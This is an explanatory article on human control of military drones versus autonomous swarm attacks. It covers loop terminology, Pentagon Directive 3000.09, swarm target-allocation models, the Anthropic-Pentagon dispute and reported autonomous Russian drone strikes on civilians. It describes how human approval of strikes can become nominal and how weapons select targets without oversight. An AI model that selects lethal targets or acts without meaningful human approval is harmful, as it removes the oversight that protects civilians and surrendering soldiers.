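# Human Point-and-Click Control of Military Robots and Autonomous Swarm Attack

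## What it means for a person to be in the loop

Military robots are uncrewed aircraft, land vehicles and boats, and a growing number of them carry weapons. In the war in Ukraine, flying robots, or drones, carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

In point-and-click control of a military robot, a person looks at a screen, marks a target and orders the strike, while the machine handles the flying or driving. In an autonomous swarm attack, a commander releases a group of machines that find targets, divide them among themselves and attack without anyone approving each strike. Arguments about which to use tend to focus on whether there is a "human in the loop", but people often mean different things by that phrase.

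A person can control one task and have no part in another. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, picks the destination but does none of the driving. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, therefore argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. For weapons, that means dividing an attack into its separate tasks.

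### One attack, step by step

Suppose that a drone with an explosive charge attacks an armoured vehicle. The attack has six steps, called the engagement sequence: find the vehicle, identify it as an enemy's, track it, decide to attack it, strike it and assess the result. American doctrine has its own names for most of these steps: find, fix, track, target and engage (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). Most of the controversy concerns target selection, the part of the "decide" step in which a person or a machine chooses this particular vehicle to attack.

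The table shows who does what under four arrangements. A link is the radio or cable connection between the operator and the drone.

| Step | Steering by hand | Point-and-click | Supervised autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Person searches the video | Person searches; software may highlight objects | Software searches an area that a commander has set | Software searches an area that a commander has set |
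| Identify | Person judges what the object is | Person judges, sometimes with a suggestion from software | Software matches the object to a type of target; a person watches | Software matches the object to a type of target |
| Track | Person keeps the camera on it | Software follows the object the person has marked | Software follows it | Software follows it |
| Decide | Person chooses the vehicle and commits to the attack | Person marks the vehicle and orders the strike | Software goes ahead unless the person stops it | Software goes ahead |
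| Strike | Person flies the drone to impact | Software steers; the person may be able to call it off | Software steers; the person can call it off while the link holds | Software steers; nobody can call it off |
| Assess | Person checks the result on video | Person checks the result on video | Person or software checks the result | Software checks, or people find out later |

Moving from steering by hand to point-and-click changes the operator's workload the most, because the machine takes over the tracking and flying. The operator's authority changes most in the next column. The drone flies in almost the same way and may dive on the same vehicle, but the person no longer chooses that vehicle and instead watches for a reason to object.

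The single "person" in the table is a simplification. CSIS describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike as taking three to six people for one first-person-view drone (a drone whose pilot sees through its camera). The roles are a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Being in the loop depends on that decision, which the pilot may not make even while flying the drone.

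People are also involved in fully autonomous attacks. Someone chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and someone launches the weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this can be enough to satisfy US policy, because "human judgment over the use of force" can consist of assessing the surroundings and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. An official can therefore truthfully say that a human exercised judgement over an attack even though no human was in the loop.

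### In, on and out

A person is *in the loop* when the attack does not go ahead until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person is *on the loop* when the machine attacks by itself while the person watches and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop* (some writers say "off"), nobody approves the individual attack after activation or can stop it.

"Chosen or approved" covers very different amounts of human involvement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2012 definition from the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which describes in-the-loop weapons as robots that "select targets and deliver force only with a human command". Under that definition, the robot selects the target and the person approves it. Someone who searches a video feed, finds a vehicle and marks it does much more than someone who accepts a box that software has drawn around it, but both are in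 the loop. Point-and-click control can work either way, so a statement that a person was in the loop is not enough to establish which of the two happened.

Armed forces have had on-the-loop weapons, which a person can stop but does not have to approve shot by shot, for decades. They are mostly used to shoot down missiles and rockets that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such systems or were developing them in 2015, among them the American Aegis system on ships and the Patriot on land. They concede that the operator may not manage to intervene before a wrong shot, but can shut the system down before it fires more. These weapons also worked under narrow conditions, defending crewed vehicles and bases and firing at objects rather than people, with operators close enough to disable the hardware by hand. Operators could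 not physically reach a swarm on its way to attack something over the horizon, so the long record of defensive systems is weaker support for supervised attack than it may look.

The operator of a weapon with nobody in or on the loop may not know which target it will hit, or when or where, according to a 2026 explainer by Anews, a Turkish news outlet. Such a weapon can be simple. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a land mine and a toaster both use very simple switches and work without a human once someone has set them going. The two differ in risk because they perform different tasks.

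DiNapoli thinks the image of a loop is no longer useful. In his view it suited simple, linear systems, and placing a human in or on the loop now mostly reassures people that somebody will be accountable. This objection is strongest where software has shaped the choice long before anyone sees a target on a screen. CSIS makes a related argument that software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can select and attack targets without an operator. For one drone and one vehicle, though, the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop" still work tolerably well if whoever uses them specifies the task.

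### The Pentagon's definitions

The US Department of Defense has avoided the loop in its own policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted of the 2012 version that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears there. The 2023 version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, which a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update. It has three categories ("engage" is the military word for attack):

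- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* is one that, after activation, its users mean to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator".
- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
- An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon system whose design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.

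The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the popular ones: semi-autonomous is in the loop, operator-supervised is on the loop, and autonomous is out of the loop. The match is good enough for most purposes, but the loop terms suggest three separate categories, while the Directive has two and counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. A general who promises only that a human will be on the loop has therefore allowed a supervised swarm that selects its own targets, which a promise of "no autonomous weapons" in the Directive's sense would rule out.

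Hand steering probably falls outside all three categories, since the Directive does not apply to munitions that the operator guides manually.

The definitions also overlap. A semi-autonomous weapon is one that people *intend* to use only on targets an operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon *can* select its own. A drone with both abilities, whose users always approve the target themselves, seems to fit both definitions. The Directive's approval rules reduce the problem by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous, but some overlap remains because a mode still depends partly on how people intend to use the weapon.

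### Why a homing weapon counts as semi-autonomous

*Terminal guidance* is onboard software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target already chosen. Armed forces want it because the link between operator and weapon is fragile. Jamming, terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth can cut the link, and CSIS calls dependence on it the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. With terminal guidance, a drone that loses its link after the operator has marked a target can still finish the attack. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes an example, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight path even after losing the radio signal.

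So for the last seconds, nobody may be steering the weapon or able to call it back. This still counts as human control because the Directive's test is who selected the target, and a person did that before the machine took over. Lipton (2023), reporting for the *New York Times*, quotes Paul Scharre's comparison of such a weapon to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect", where an officer has chosen the suspect the dog chases.

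The comparison is harder to apply when the weapon's sensor switches on only after launch. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then turned towards the noise of a ship's propeller. It was tied to one ship because the crew found a ship first and fired at it. The Directive accepts modern missiles of this type on the same reasoning, provided that crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in view when the sensor switches on.

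Scharre and Horowitz compare two weapons that both destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes. It has no time to search, so a crew has to know of a particular radar before firing or the missile is wasted. The Israeli Harpy can stay up for at least 2.7 hours and fly a search pattern over a wide area, and its operators launch it with no particular radar in mind. A searching weapon differs from a homing missile in its flight time and search area, which determine what the person has to know at launch, and its sensor need not be any more sophisticated.

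Some critics reply that any weapon that finds its target after launch selects that target itself, whatever its crew intended. Scharre and Horowitz answer that autonomous weapons would then be some seventy years old and the debate would be pointless. That shows only that the critics' definition would be inconvenient. The comparison of the two anti-radar weapons is a better answer, because a person knows what is about to be hit in only one of the two cases.

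Under the Directive, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. Just Security described a case in which a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The Directive doesn't make clear whether drones that then hunt for single tanks in the area are still attacking the group that a person selected. It seems a stretch to say they are, at least once they can no longer tell tanks of that formation from any others nearby.

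### How many robots, and who selects

That example involved a swarm, and swarms bring in a second confusion. A *swarm* is a group of robots that coordinate with one another instead of each having its own operator to steer it. *Convergence* is what happens when several of them move to attack the same target or group of targets. Both words describe how machines move and share out work. Neither tells you who picked the target. A swarm can converge on a vehicle that a person marked a minute ago, and a single drone can go out alone and select its own. The number of robots and the choice of target are separate questions, and real systems suggest that all four combinations are possible:

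| | A person selects or approves the target | The machine selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| **One robot** | Switchblade 600, earlier versions (United States) | Harpy (Israel) |
| **Several robots** | Altius 600 and 700 teams, as their maker described their use in 2023 (United States) | Ten drones in Ukraine, on a developer's account from 2026 |

The left-hand column is better documented. Operators piloted the earlier Switchblade 600, a small one-way attack drone, until its final dive. Anduril, the American company that makes the Altius drones, advertises "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". According to Just Security, an Altius can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril's marketing describes the operator as on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision once the drone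 has identified a potential target. If so, the person is in the loop, though in the weaker sense of approving a target the drone has found. The evidence for the operator's role comes from the company's own statements, and a change of rules could move the same drones into the right-hand column without changing the hardware.

Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is about as clear a case as exists of a weapon that selects its own target, though only among radars. The remaining cell has the weakest evidence. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces used ten drones to identify and attack targets with no human in the loop. According to the source, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the drones had lost their link and relied on onboard AI. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The account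 does not establish that the ten drones coordinated with one another, so they may not have been a swarm.

Outsiders often can't tell which cell an attack belongs in. After a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, investigators found a computer chip and cameras in it but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had flown fully autonomously. A missing antenna is good evidence that nobody could steer the drone or call it off, but weaker evidence that the drone chose its own target, because a weapon that flies to a place somebody chose before launch doesn't need an antenna.

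Experts disagree about whether any system in service belongs in the fully autonomous column of the first table. Ukrainian intelligence calls Russia's V2U drone autonomous, and Just Security reports that it can perceive, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS says in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, though Russia is closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

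### Three views

There are three main views on how armed forces should use these machines. The first is that a person should choose every target, however many robots take part and however much of the flying they do. The second is that swarms should find and attack targets themselves, because communication links fail and operators are scarce. The third, a middle position, is that commanders should set limits in advance on the area, duration and kind of target, then keep someone on the loop who can halt the attack.

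Much of the disagreement is about facts, including how much time a human decision takes, whether the delay loses engagements, and whether people or machines make worse mistakes when the link drops or the target is hard to make out. The rest is legal and moral, including who is responsible for a wrongful attack when nobody chose the victim, and whether the law should define the human role or leave it to commanders.

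## The case for a person choosing every target

Even if a person must choose every target, software can still do nearly everything else, as a 2026 demonstration on a Maryland farm showed.

### Five drones and one button

Auterion, an American drone software company, ran the demonstration. Katrina Manson described it for Bloomberg in August 2026, and InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) relays her article in Ukrainian. Five small four-rotor drones rose from a cornfield and formed a V. Their target, a working British tank from the Cold War, stood at the far end of the field. The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera, marked five patches of pixels on the tank, flipped up a red plastic cover and pressed one button.

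Software controlled the rest of the attack. Each drone tracked its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. The five drones carried chalk instead of explosive. They flew about 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another, and one of them caught fire.

The operator chose the tank, the five places on it that the drones should hit, and when the attack should start. The software decided how each drone flew and how to correct its course, but none of those choices could change what the drones attacked. The same seems to be true of the company's swarm software, Nemyx, in general. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint from *The Economist*, cites Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, as saying that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. The target therefore stays the same, though the operator may not know which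 drone will hit it.

It is less clear whether anyone could have stopped the attack after the click. Bloomberg's account mentions no way to recall the drones and compares them to missiles that nothing can divert. Even with an abort button, the operator would have little time to use it, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in ten seconds. If the crew of a real tank had climbed out with their hands up during those ten seconds, the drones would probably have hit it anyway. The operator is therefore approving the attack based on what the screen shows at the click, and assuming that nothing important will change before impact.

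Letting an operator choose a target from a live picture is fairly safe compared with some risks that armed forces already take. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2015 paper on autonomy and later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, is interviewed in Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He points out that when a pilot fires a homing missile at a suspected enemy radar, nobody supervises it after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. The pilot acts on a belief about what is at a location, while the operator in Maryland could see the target itself.

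In Auterion's system, the human check on each target is a rule that people could change. Meier says that a human commander currently always checks a target found by AI before a drone may strike it, but that the technology can already carry out the whole process without a commander. He says that whether to require the check is a political decision, and he wants no part in the debate.

Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, sells Ukrainian forces a system called Pasika. According to the Straits Times, it handles communications, navigation and route planning for first-person-view drones. The drones fly themselves to an area that people have set beforehand and circle there, in radio contact with one another. They attack only when the operator tells them to strike targets that the operator has identified.

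An operator in the 11th Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. This is one soldier's assessment, without figures, but it suggests that some of the delay people blame on human decisions is really flight time. With Pasika, the drones have already done most of their flying when the operator picks a target, though the operator still needs a working link at that moment.

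### What a target description leaves out

Software that selects targets works from a description, such as the shape of a vehicle or the look of a person carrying a rifle. The description "a person in enemy uniform, with a rifle, inside this area" fits an enemy rifleman, but it also fits a man about to throw down his rifle and surrender, and a wounded man lying beside his weapon. The law of war forbids attacks on people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A looser description, "a person with a rifle", also fits friendly troops who have just captured the position and a farmer guarding his animals.

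Ray Ramos, who led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, makes the argument from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point (Ramos, 2026). A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at an upstairs window could be hanging out laundry or getting ready to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers judge which it is from behaviour, context and social cues, whereas software only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

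Ramos thinks that more data and computing power won't close this gap. That is hard to establish, since a program could learn to recognise raised hands, and programs will probably get better at it. His argument is more convincing when applied to target descriptions. Whoever writes one has to foresee the exceptions, and in a street full of people some exceptions will be new. A person who meets one can notice that something is odd without having a category for it, and can hold fire because of that doubt.

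One such refusal occurred during a Pentagon trial in June 2026. The programme, Swarm Forge, tests autonomous drone swarms from competing companies. In this trial, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones in a realistic scenario. According to the Bloomberg report, some of them proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups outside the area of operations. Human commanders rejected the targets. A defence official thought the software had fallen back on earlier training, in which it learned to identify white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert.

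The official described the people in these trials as neither quite in the loop nor quite out of it. If a commander had to confirm each choice, they were in the loop. The case is good evidence for human approval because a person could easily see the error, while the software got both the type of vehicle and the place wrong.

### A firefight in 2009

Ramos's own story is more awkward for his side. In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Khowst. The Rangers had taken casualties and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet, and smoke from a burning ammunition store was drifting up the ridge. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. All the information Ramos had indicated that the enemy was approaching, so he authorised his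 men to fire.

They fired on the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one with a gunshot and the other with a ricochet that nearly blinded him. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

He concludes that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions between them, but that letting a machine make the decision would be a mistake in close-range ground combat. He thinks AI should inform the lethal decision and a person should make it.

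The story supports the first conclusion better than the second. A person made this error, even with trained observers, good optics and radio intercepts to help him. A machine given the same reports might well have fired too, but there was none on the ridge to compare him with. The useful lesson is that three reports that agree can all be wrong, perhaps for the same reason, so someone about to approve an attack needs a way to find the evidence against it.

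The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics of autonomous weapons assume an ideal human soldier, who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers do neither reliably after twenty hours of climbing and fighting. Heller is right that the fair comparison is between actual machines and actual people. But human approval can still be worth having as a second check, even if people are unreliable on their own. The commanders in the Swarm Forge trial, for example, caught an error the software had made. Approval helps less when the person sees only the machine's sensor data, or relies on the machine's interpretation of it.

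Ramos doesn't ask for a person at every strike, and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there is little to confuse with a target. The Blaze's *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare* (2026), an opinion article in favour of autonomous weapons, reaches nearly the same conclusion. It would let machines attack warships on their own in a declared conflict zone in the Taiwan Strait, but would require a human to authorise each engagement in a dense city such as Tehran. The argument from context is strong where soldiers and civilians share the streets but much weaker for a warship in waters that civilian traffic has left, so requiring a person to choose every target probably goes too far.

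### Cautious people who stop short of this view

Some of the best-known voices for caution turn out to want something less than a person at each strike.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a special forces conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how AI enters into the use of lethal force. But according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026), he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, if humans have confidence it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". A commander could meet that condition by testing a system thoroughly and limiting where it operates, without approving individual strikes. Melissa Johnson, the command's top acquisition official, came closer to the view that a person should choose every target when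 she said of AI that "it's not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it", though she was talking largely about relieving people of mundane work.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, fell out with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive set out the reasons in February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and that the weapons also needed oversight and guardrails which did not exist. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

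Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and attacking targets. A supervised swarm that picks its own targets may well fall outside that definition. He also said that partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracy, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". Anthropic's limit is therefore mostly a judgement about how reliable AI is in 2026, and better software and oversight could remove the reason for it. He came closest to Ramos's view when he said that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that professional troops show every day.

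In response to Anthropic's fears, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement" (NOTUS, *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon's Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards*). But he said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate "how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon's Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*).

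A commander could meet a requirement for "human involvement" just by launching a swarm into a chosen area, so it is as weak as the "human judgment" standard in US policy. Human Rights Watch says in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon memo on AI from January apparently dropped even the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

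The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, made the more practical objection that he couldn't predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. SecurityWeek reports that this was his answer after Anthropic offered an exception for each scenario he raised in three months of talks, including one with a drone swarm. If his account is right, Anthropic was more flexible about swarms than its public position suggests, and the two sides differed mainly over who would decide the next case. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said in March that operational decisions belong to the military and that Anthropic's exceptions concerned only broad areas of use.

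By the time of that statement the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and it has since stopped using the company's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. A federal judge in California ruled for the company in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. Neither ruling settles who should choose targets, but part of the appeals court's reasoning is relevant to the argument. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about loss of life if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The Pentagon treated the software's capacity to refuse as a risk, but people who want a human at each strike want one there largely because a human can refuse.

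### When a click is a decision

The main objection to this view is that an operator can press the button without deciding anything. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article about Ukraine, describes safeguards that exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review. One of its examples is Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week. Avengers doesn't fire weapons, and people still validate the targets. Ukrainian officials say the platform is meant to filter, not to replace human judgement.

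But at 12,000 a week, one analyst working day and night would have about 50 seconds to check each one, and ten sharing the work would have a little over eight minutes. Tired analysts may start to accept whatever the software proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised a similar worry at a hearing in Washington in September 2026.

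The objection is correct about some approvals, so anyone who wants a person to choose every target has to say which approvals count as decisions. An approval that fails any of four conditions is not much of a decision.

The operator needs enough *information*, which means a current view of the target and its surroundings, not only a cropped image with a box around it. The operator also needs to know how the software tends to fail. DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes a West Point project on what commanders need if they are to use autonomous weapons responsibly. The cadets chose understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning, and they defined understanding to include the weapon's capabilities and limits. The same knowledge helps someone who approves single strikes. A commander who knows that the software was trained on white Toyotas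 will check a white Chevrolet more carefully. Ramos's firefight is a reason to show the operator evidence against the target as well as evidence for it.

The person needs enough *time* to look, ask a question and get an answer. A lone tank in an empty field may take seconds, while the figure at the window may take minutes of watching. What the weapon does when time runs out matters just as much. If it attacks unless somebody objects, the person is no longer in the loop, even if the manual says otherwise. Pasika's drones circle and wait for a decision for as long as their batteries last.

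The operator must have the authority to refuse, and a refusal has to stop the weapon. This is harder to arrange when several people crew one drone. In the Ukrainian and Russian teams that CSIS describes, the commander decides whether to attack, but the pilot may have the best view and be the one who sees a white cloth waving from a trench. If the pilot raises a doubt, the attack must stop until the commander has answered it.

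Finally, there should be *no penalty for refusing*. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the two possible mistakes have such different consequences for the operator. If an operator holds fire and the enemy then kills friendly soldiers, everyone knows whose decision it was, but an operator who approves a bad suggestion can point to the software. Ramos would have had to hold fire against the word of his own snipers while the enemy was reportedly closing in. No army can remove that pressure, but it can promise not to punish honest refusals and avoid judging crews by the number of strikes they complete. Having to click without any real say can also harm the operator. *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article about teams of people and machines, warns that such teams may expose their human members to new kinds of moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe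 was wrong.

Designers and commanders set most of the conditions for an operator's decision in advance. Designers decide what appears on the screen, and commanders decide how many people share the queue. The Cipher Brief concludes that accountability can't rest on a final click under fire, and recommends keeping a human in the loop for slow decisions with high stakes. It would let supervised interceptors shoot down incoming drones without separate approval. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, likewise urges the Pentagon to define human judgement across the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

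The click still has value under both proposals, but they suggest that an armed force that can't meet the four conditions should stop saying its operators choose the targets, and should judge the system as one that selects its own. The force could check whether it meets the conditions by using its own records of how long operators looked at each target, how often they refused, and whether they caught false targets that trainers had planted in the queue. If an operator has approved thousands of targets without a single refusal, either the software is exceptionally accurate or the operator has stopped checking. The commanders at Swarm Forge did refuse, but they were taking part in a trial and were not under fire.

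## The case for swarms that find and attack targets themselves

If a tired operator who clicks through hundreds of targets isn't really deciding anything, an armed force could stop requiring the clicks and release a swarm that finds and attacks targets itself.

Software in such a swarm has to pick the targets and assign them to robots. Assigning them is much less controversial, because a person can supply the list of targets. Supporters often argue for both at once, though some of their reasons support only the assigning.

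### Four ways to share out targets

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, described four models of how a swarm can coordinate, from the most centralised to the least.

Under *centralised control*, every robot reports to one planner, which gives each robot its own task. The planner has all the information in one place and can find a good plan quickly. But it needs links that carry a lot of data, and detailed orders can go out of date when a battle changes fast.

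*Hierarchical control* groups the robots into squads. A program directs each squad and follows orders from a controller above it, as a sergeant follows a lieutenant's. The squad can then react to local events without waiting for orders from the top of the chain.

In *coordination by consensus*, the robots message one another and decide who does what by a vote or an auction. In an auction, each robot bids for a target, for example by announcing how soon it could get there, and the robot with the best bid gets the target. Coordination by consensus can work over links too weak for central planning.

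*Emergent coordination* needs no direct messages between robots, so an enemy has none to jam. Each robot reacts to what the others are doing, as birds do in a flock, or to changes the others have made to their surroundings, as termites do when they build. Scharre concedes that people may not be able to predict what such a swarm will do.

Scharre compares decentralised swarms to the Allied paratroopers of D-Day. The airdrop scattered them over Normandy and wrecked the plan, but the Germans found it nearly impossible to counter small groups that turned up everywhere. He thinks an order as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" can be enough for such a force. It may be enough for soldiers, who would understand that it didn't cover a Norman farmer, but someone would have to write that exception into a robot's software.

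A person can have a role in any of the four models. Scharre suggests dividing the human work on a large swarm, with one person monitoring the condition of the vehicles, another setting the goals and a third approving risky actions such as the use of force.

### Three robots and three targets

Suppose three robots, A, B and C, have to divide three targets among themselves. The table shows how many minutes each robot would need to reach each target.

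| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot A** | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| **Robot B** | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| **Robot C** | 8 | 6 | 4 |

A central planner can compare all six ways of pairing the three robots with the three targets. The best plan sends A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3. The robots travel for a total of 10 minutes, and the last one arrives after 4 minutes.

In a simple auction, each robot bids its travel time to its nearest target. A bids 2 minutes for target 1, B bids 3 minutes for the same target, and C bids 4 minutes for target 3. A and C win, so B has to take target 2, which is 9 minutes away, and the total rises to 15 minutes. The auction still covers every target. More rounds of bidding could find a better plan but would take time and more messages.

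Then suppose that jamming blocks only one message, A's bid to B. A has received B's bid of 3 minutes for target 1 and heads there because its own bid is lower. B has received no bid below 3 minutes for that target, so it heads there too. C goes to target 3, which leaves no robot going to target 2, even though all three have followed the rules correctly.

If a designer forbids any robot to move until the others have confirmed its claim, a robot that has lost its link never moves, and the swarm fails in the conditions people wanted it for. With a central planner, a lost order would probably leave one robot idle instead of sending two to the same place. With emergent coordination, B would have to see A turn towards target 1, and smoke or trees could block its view.

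None of this depends on whether a person or a machine chose the targets. Auterion, the company behind the Maryland demonstration, has also demonstrated a similar three-target attack in Florida. By the company's account in Defense and Munitions, one operator assigned the targets and authorised the strikes, while software flew the drones and kept them out of one another's way.

### When robots converge on one target

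A commander may want more than one robot to attack the same target, as with the five drones that hit one tank in Maryland. The commander may also send a spare in case the first robot fails, and some software sends another robot after a miss.

Convergence is a fault when no plan called for it, as with robots A and B. Someone watching from the ground couldn't tell planned from unplanned convergence, because both look like two machines diving on one vehicle. An investigator would need to see the plan and the message log.

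A fault of this kind mostly hurts the attacker, because it wastes a weapon and leaves a target untouched. Robots that converge on one target by design can do more harm if the target is wrong. Robots running the same software are likely to misidentify a target in the same way, so a swarm that coordinates perfectly may hit the wrong vehicle several times.

### How close existing systems come

The radar-hunting Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Its ability to select a radar by itself is established, though this doesn't make it a swarm. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* cites Harpy as a precedent for newer drones but describes no particular Harpy strike in combat, and Harpy's decades in service don't prove that one took place.

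Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, has some of a swarm's coordination. A crew can fire several at once, and according to The Straits Times the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on. If the crew fires at a column of tanks it has seen, it has chosen the group and the missiles only divide up the tanks, but if it fires into an area where there might be tanks, the missiles select the targets. The Straits Times gives no combat example, so its account doesn't show whether Brimstones have selected targets in war.

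Russia's V2U loitering munition matters more to the argument, because reports say it both coordinates with others and selects targets in combat. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence as saying that the V2U's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The first known combat use was in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered drones, thought Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

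The drones in a group have wings of different colours. The Straits Times describes how a red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. This resembles Scharre's emergent coordination, with a fixed order like Brimstone's added, and it works without radio messages. One weakness, similar to the lost bid in the toy example, is that a drone may attack out of turn if it loses sight of the one ahead, and the drones behind it then follow.

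Beskrestnov reported that a "swarm of seven" attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. The drones formed a circle, then dived on vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. He believes the drones found these targets and selected them for attack themselves. Long War Journal more cautiously suggests that, if the drones did find civilian targets by themselves, the software may have misidentified them as military, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as valid targets because Ukrainian troops use them. It's also possible that someone chose the depot before launch, since seven drones sent to a fixed place could have formed the same circle. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) counts a market attack as an AI incident, but it relies on press reports and adds no independent confirmation.

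Sources also disagree about whether the V2U has an operator. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, partly because Ukrainian analysts found no communication parts for an operator in the drones they examined. Long War Journal, however, reports that Ukrainian intelligence found a router and a Ukrainian SIM card, and says that a person can fly the drone by hand over the mobile network. The two accounts may concern different versions, since Russia has changed the design over time. The claim that the V2U has selected its own targets in combat is serious and has some physical evidence behind it. But most of that evidence comes from one side in the war, and it is better evidence of what the drone can do than of what happened in any one attack.

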